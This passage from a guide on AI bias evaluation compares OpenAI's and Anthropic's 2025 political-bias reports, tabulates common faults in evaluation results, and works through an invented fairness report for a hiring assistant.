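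None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six checks, because two of the checks were still proposals. The study shows that such faults happen but doesn't measure how common they are. Li and colleagues ask testers to publish a log of every fault they find, including the number it produced and how much the repair changed that number.

### How two companies report political bias

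Political bias is treating people or views differently according to their political side. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of it in late 2025. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the scores are out of date, but readers can still compare the two reports on the same questions.

| Question | Anthropic, November 2025 | OpenAI, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the construct? | Equally helpful answers to requests from opposing sides | Five faults in an answer, such as giving personal opinions or covering one side |
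| What are the items? | 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics | About 500 prompts on 100 topics, each with five slants |
| How many runs? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who grades? | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two other models as a check | GPT-5 thinking, refined with the help of reference answers |
| What is the uncertainty? | Confidence intervals, with a warning that new runs may fall outside them | None in the text |
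| Is there a check on real use? | No | Yes, a sample of ChatGPT traffic |

The two tests could give the same model different results without either being wrong. A model that amplified every user's politics could do well on Anthropic's main measure, because it would help both sides with equal enthusiasm. It would do badly on the test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), where amplifying the user's slant is one of the five faults.

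Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 94% for even-handedness and GPT-5 a score of 89%. But Claude ran with the system prompt from Anthropic's app, to which Anthropic had recently added instructions about political even-handedness, while GPT-5 ran without a system prompt. The scores therefore compare a product with a bare model. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. It also treats the four highest scores, from 94% to 97%, as similar, which is sensible given its warning about new runs.

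Each company used one of its own models to grade its own models. Anthropic reports that the even-handedness scores GPT-5 gave correlated at 0.86 with those Sonnet 4.5 gave. If that correlation is across the six models in the main test, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.98, so it is weak evidence that the choice of grader hardly matters. Anthropic also notes in its appendix that the GPT-5 check covered only 250 prompts. OpenAI doesn't report how often its grader agreed with people. Neither company reports its grader's error rates separately for left-leaning and right-leaning requests.

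OpenAI says its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. The size of that improvement is hard to judge because even OpenAI's reference answers, written to show objectivity, scored above zero, and OpenAI's text doesn't give their score. If they scored 0.05, a drop from 0.107 (GPT-4o's worst-case score) to 0.075 would cut the total by 30% but the part above the reference score by 56%.

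The best feature of OpenAI's report is its sample of real traffic, which few testers can see. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, up to 1% of those could be biased under this estimate. Even if the grader had flagged nothing, OpenAI would have needed about 30,000 responses to establish a rate below 0.01% with 95% confidence. OpenAI doesn't give the sample size in the text, or any human check on how many biased responses the grader missed.

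Overall, Anthropic's report is easier to check. It includes the prompts and grading instructions, and where one of Sonnet 4.5's results was corrected from 28% to 35%, it gives both figures and the date, though not the cause of the error. Its main gap is that it does not compare its results with real use or with users' own judgements. It gave Grok 4 a score of 96%, but people in the survey described by Stanford Graduate School of Business saw a strong left-leaning slant in xAI's models. The survey may have covered earlier versions of Grok, and equal helpfulness is not the same as a neutral tone, but a buyer who cares how the answers come across would want both measures.

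### Diagnosing a suspicious result

Many of the faults in this and earlier sections leave a recognisable pattern in the results.

| Pattern in the results | Likely fault | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are stable but disagree with behaviour | The test measures something else, such as how the model reacts to blunt statements | Run the real task on real documents with only the names changed |
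| The average is stable but categories move | Too few items per category, or opposite changes that cancel out | Count the items and give each category its own interval |
| Rankings flip when the wording changes | Wording matters more than the differences between models | Average over six to ten wordings, and treat close models as tied |
| Repeated runs are identical | Stored responses, or an edit that never reached the model | Compare response identifiers and the exact prompts sent |
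| The gap is exactly zero | The model approves everyone, refuses everyone or picks by position | Report each group's rate, swap the options and add a clearly unqualified applicant |
| The score is almost perfect | A reversed answer key, or items the model saw in training | Score 20 answers by hand, then try new items |
| The gap appears with only one judge | The judge makes different mistakes for different groups | Have people label answers about each group |
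| The interval is very narrow but the test uses few names | The analysis counts repeated names as independent | Compute one gap per pair of names |
| A new training method wins by a point or two | Luck in the training seed | Ask how many models the developer trained with each method |

A pattern in the results suggests what to check first but doesn't prove the cause. For instance, model rankings can flip when the wording changes because the models are nearly tied, or because one wording hints that the prompt is a test.

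Reading raw answers is a good first step because it takes about an hour and can expose several of these faults at once. NFHA found invented content and broken prompt templates this way in its housing test, after automatic scoring had missed them.

### A model report

Suppose the firm tests its hiring assistant and publishes the result as "Gender fairness: 94%". The table below reports the same invented test in a form a reader can judge.

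| Entry | Report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant recommends men for interview more often than women who send the same application. A fair assistant would treat both alike. |
| Model version | Assistant 4.2 with the firm's live instructions, at temperature 0.7. Every reply carried the same dated model name. |
| Dates | 10 and 17 November 2026 |
| Items | 1,600 applications drawn at random from last year's, each in a man's and a woman's version, with 200 pairs of names |
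| Runs | One on each date, with gaps of 6.3 and 5.7 points |
| Result | The assistant recommended 70% of men and 64% of women, a gap of 6.0 points. The 95% interval is 4.4 to 7.6, allowing for repeated names. In a typical run, 17% of pairs got different decisions. |
| Judge check | A second model sorted the written answers into yes and no. People who had not seen its labels read 200 answers about each gender. Its errors had widened the gap by about 0.5 points, so the corrected gap is 5.5 points, with an interval of 2.8 to 8.2. |
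| Behavioural check | Since September, recruiters have invited 90% of the people the assistant recommended and 5% of the others, with no clear difference by gender. The gap in invitations should therefore be about 5 points. |
| Conclusions not supported | That the gap is the same at other firms or will survive an update, or that the assistant is fair by race or age |

A reader can't tell what "94%" means. Here it is 100 minus the gap, but the firm could have used the same answers to report 91%, by dividing the women's rate by the men's, or 83%, by counting the pairs that got the same decision.

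The full report also shows that most of the uncertainty in the corrected gap comes from the 400 answers that people labelled, not from the 1,600 applications, so the firm should pay for more labels before more runs. If a regulator approves only assistants with a gap below 5 points, it could read a score of 94% as a comfortable pass or a narrow fail. The interval from 2.8 to 8.2 includes 5, so the test hasn't settled whether the assistant passes.
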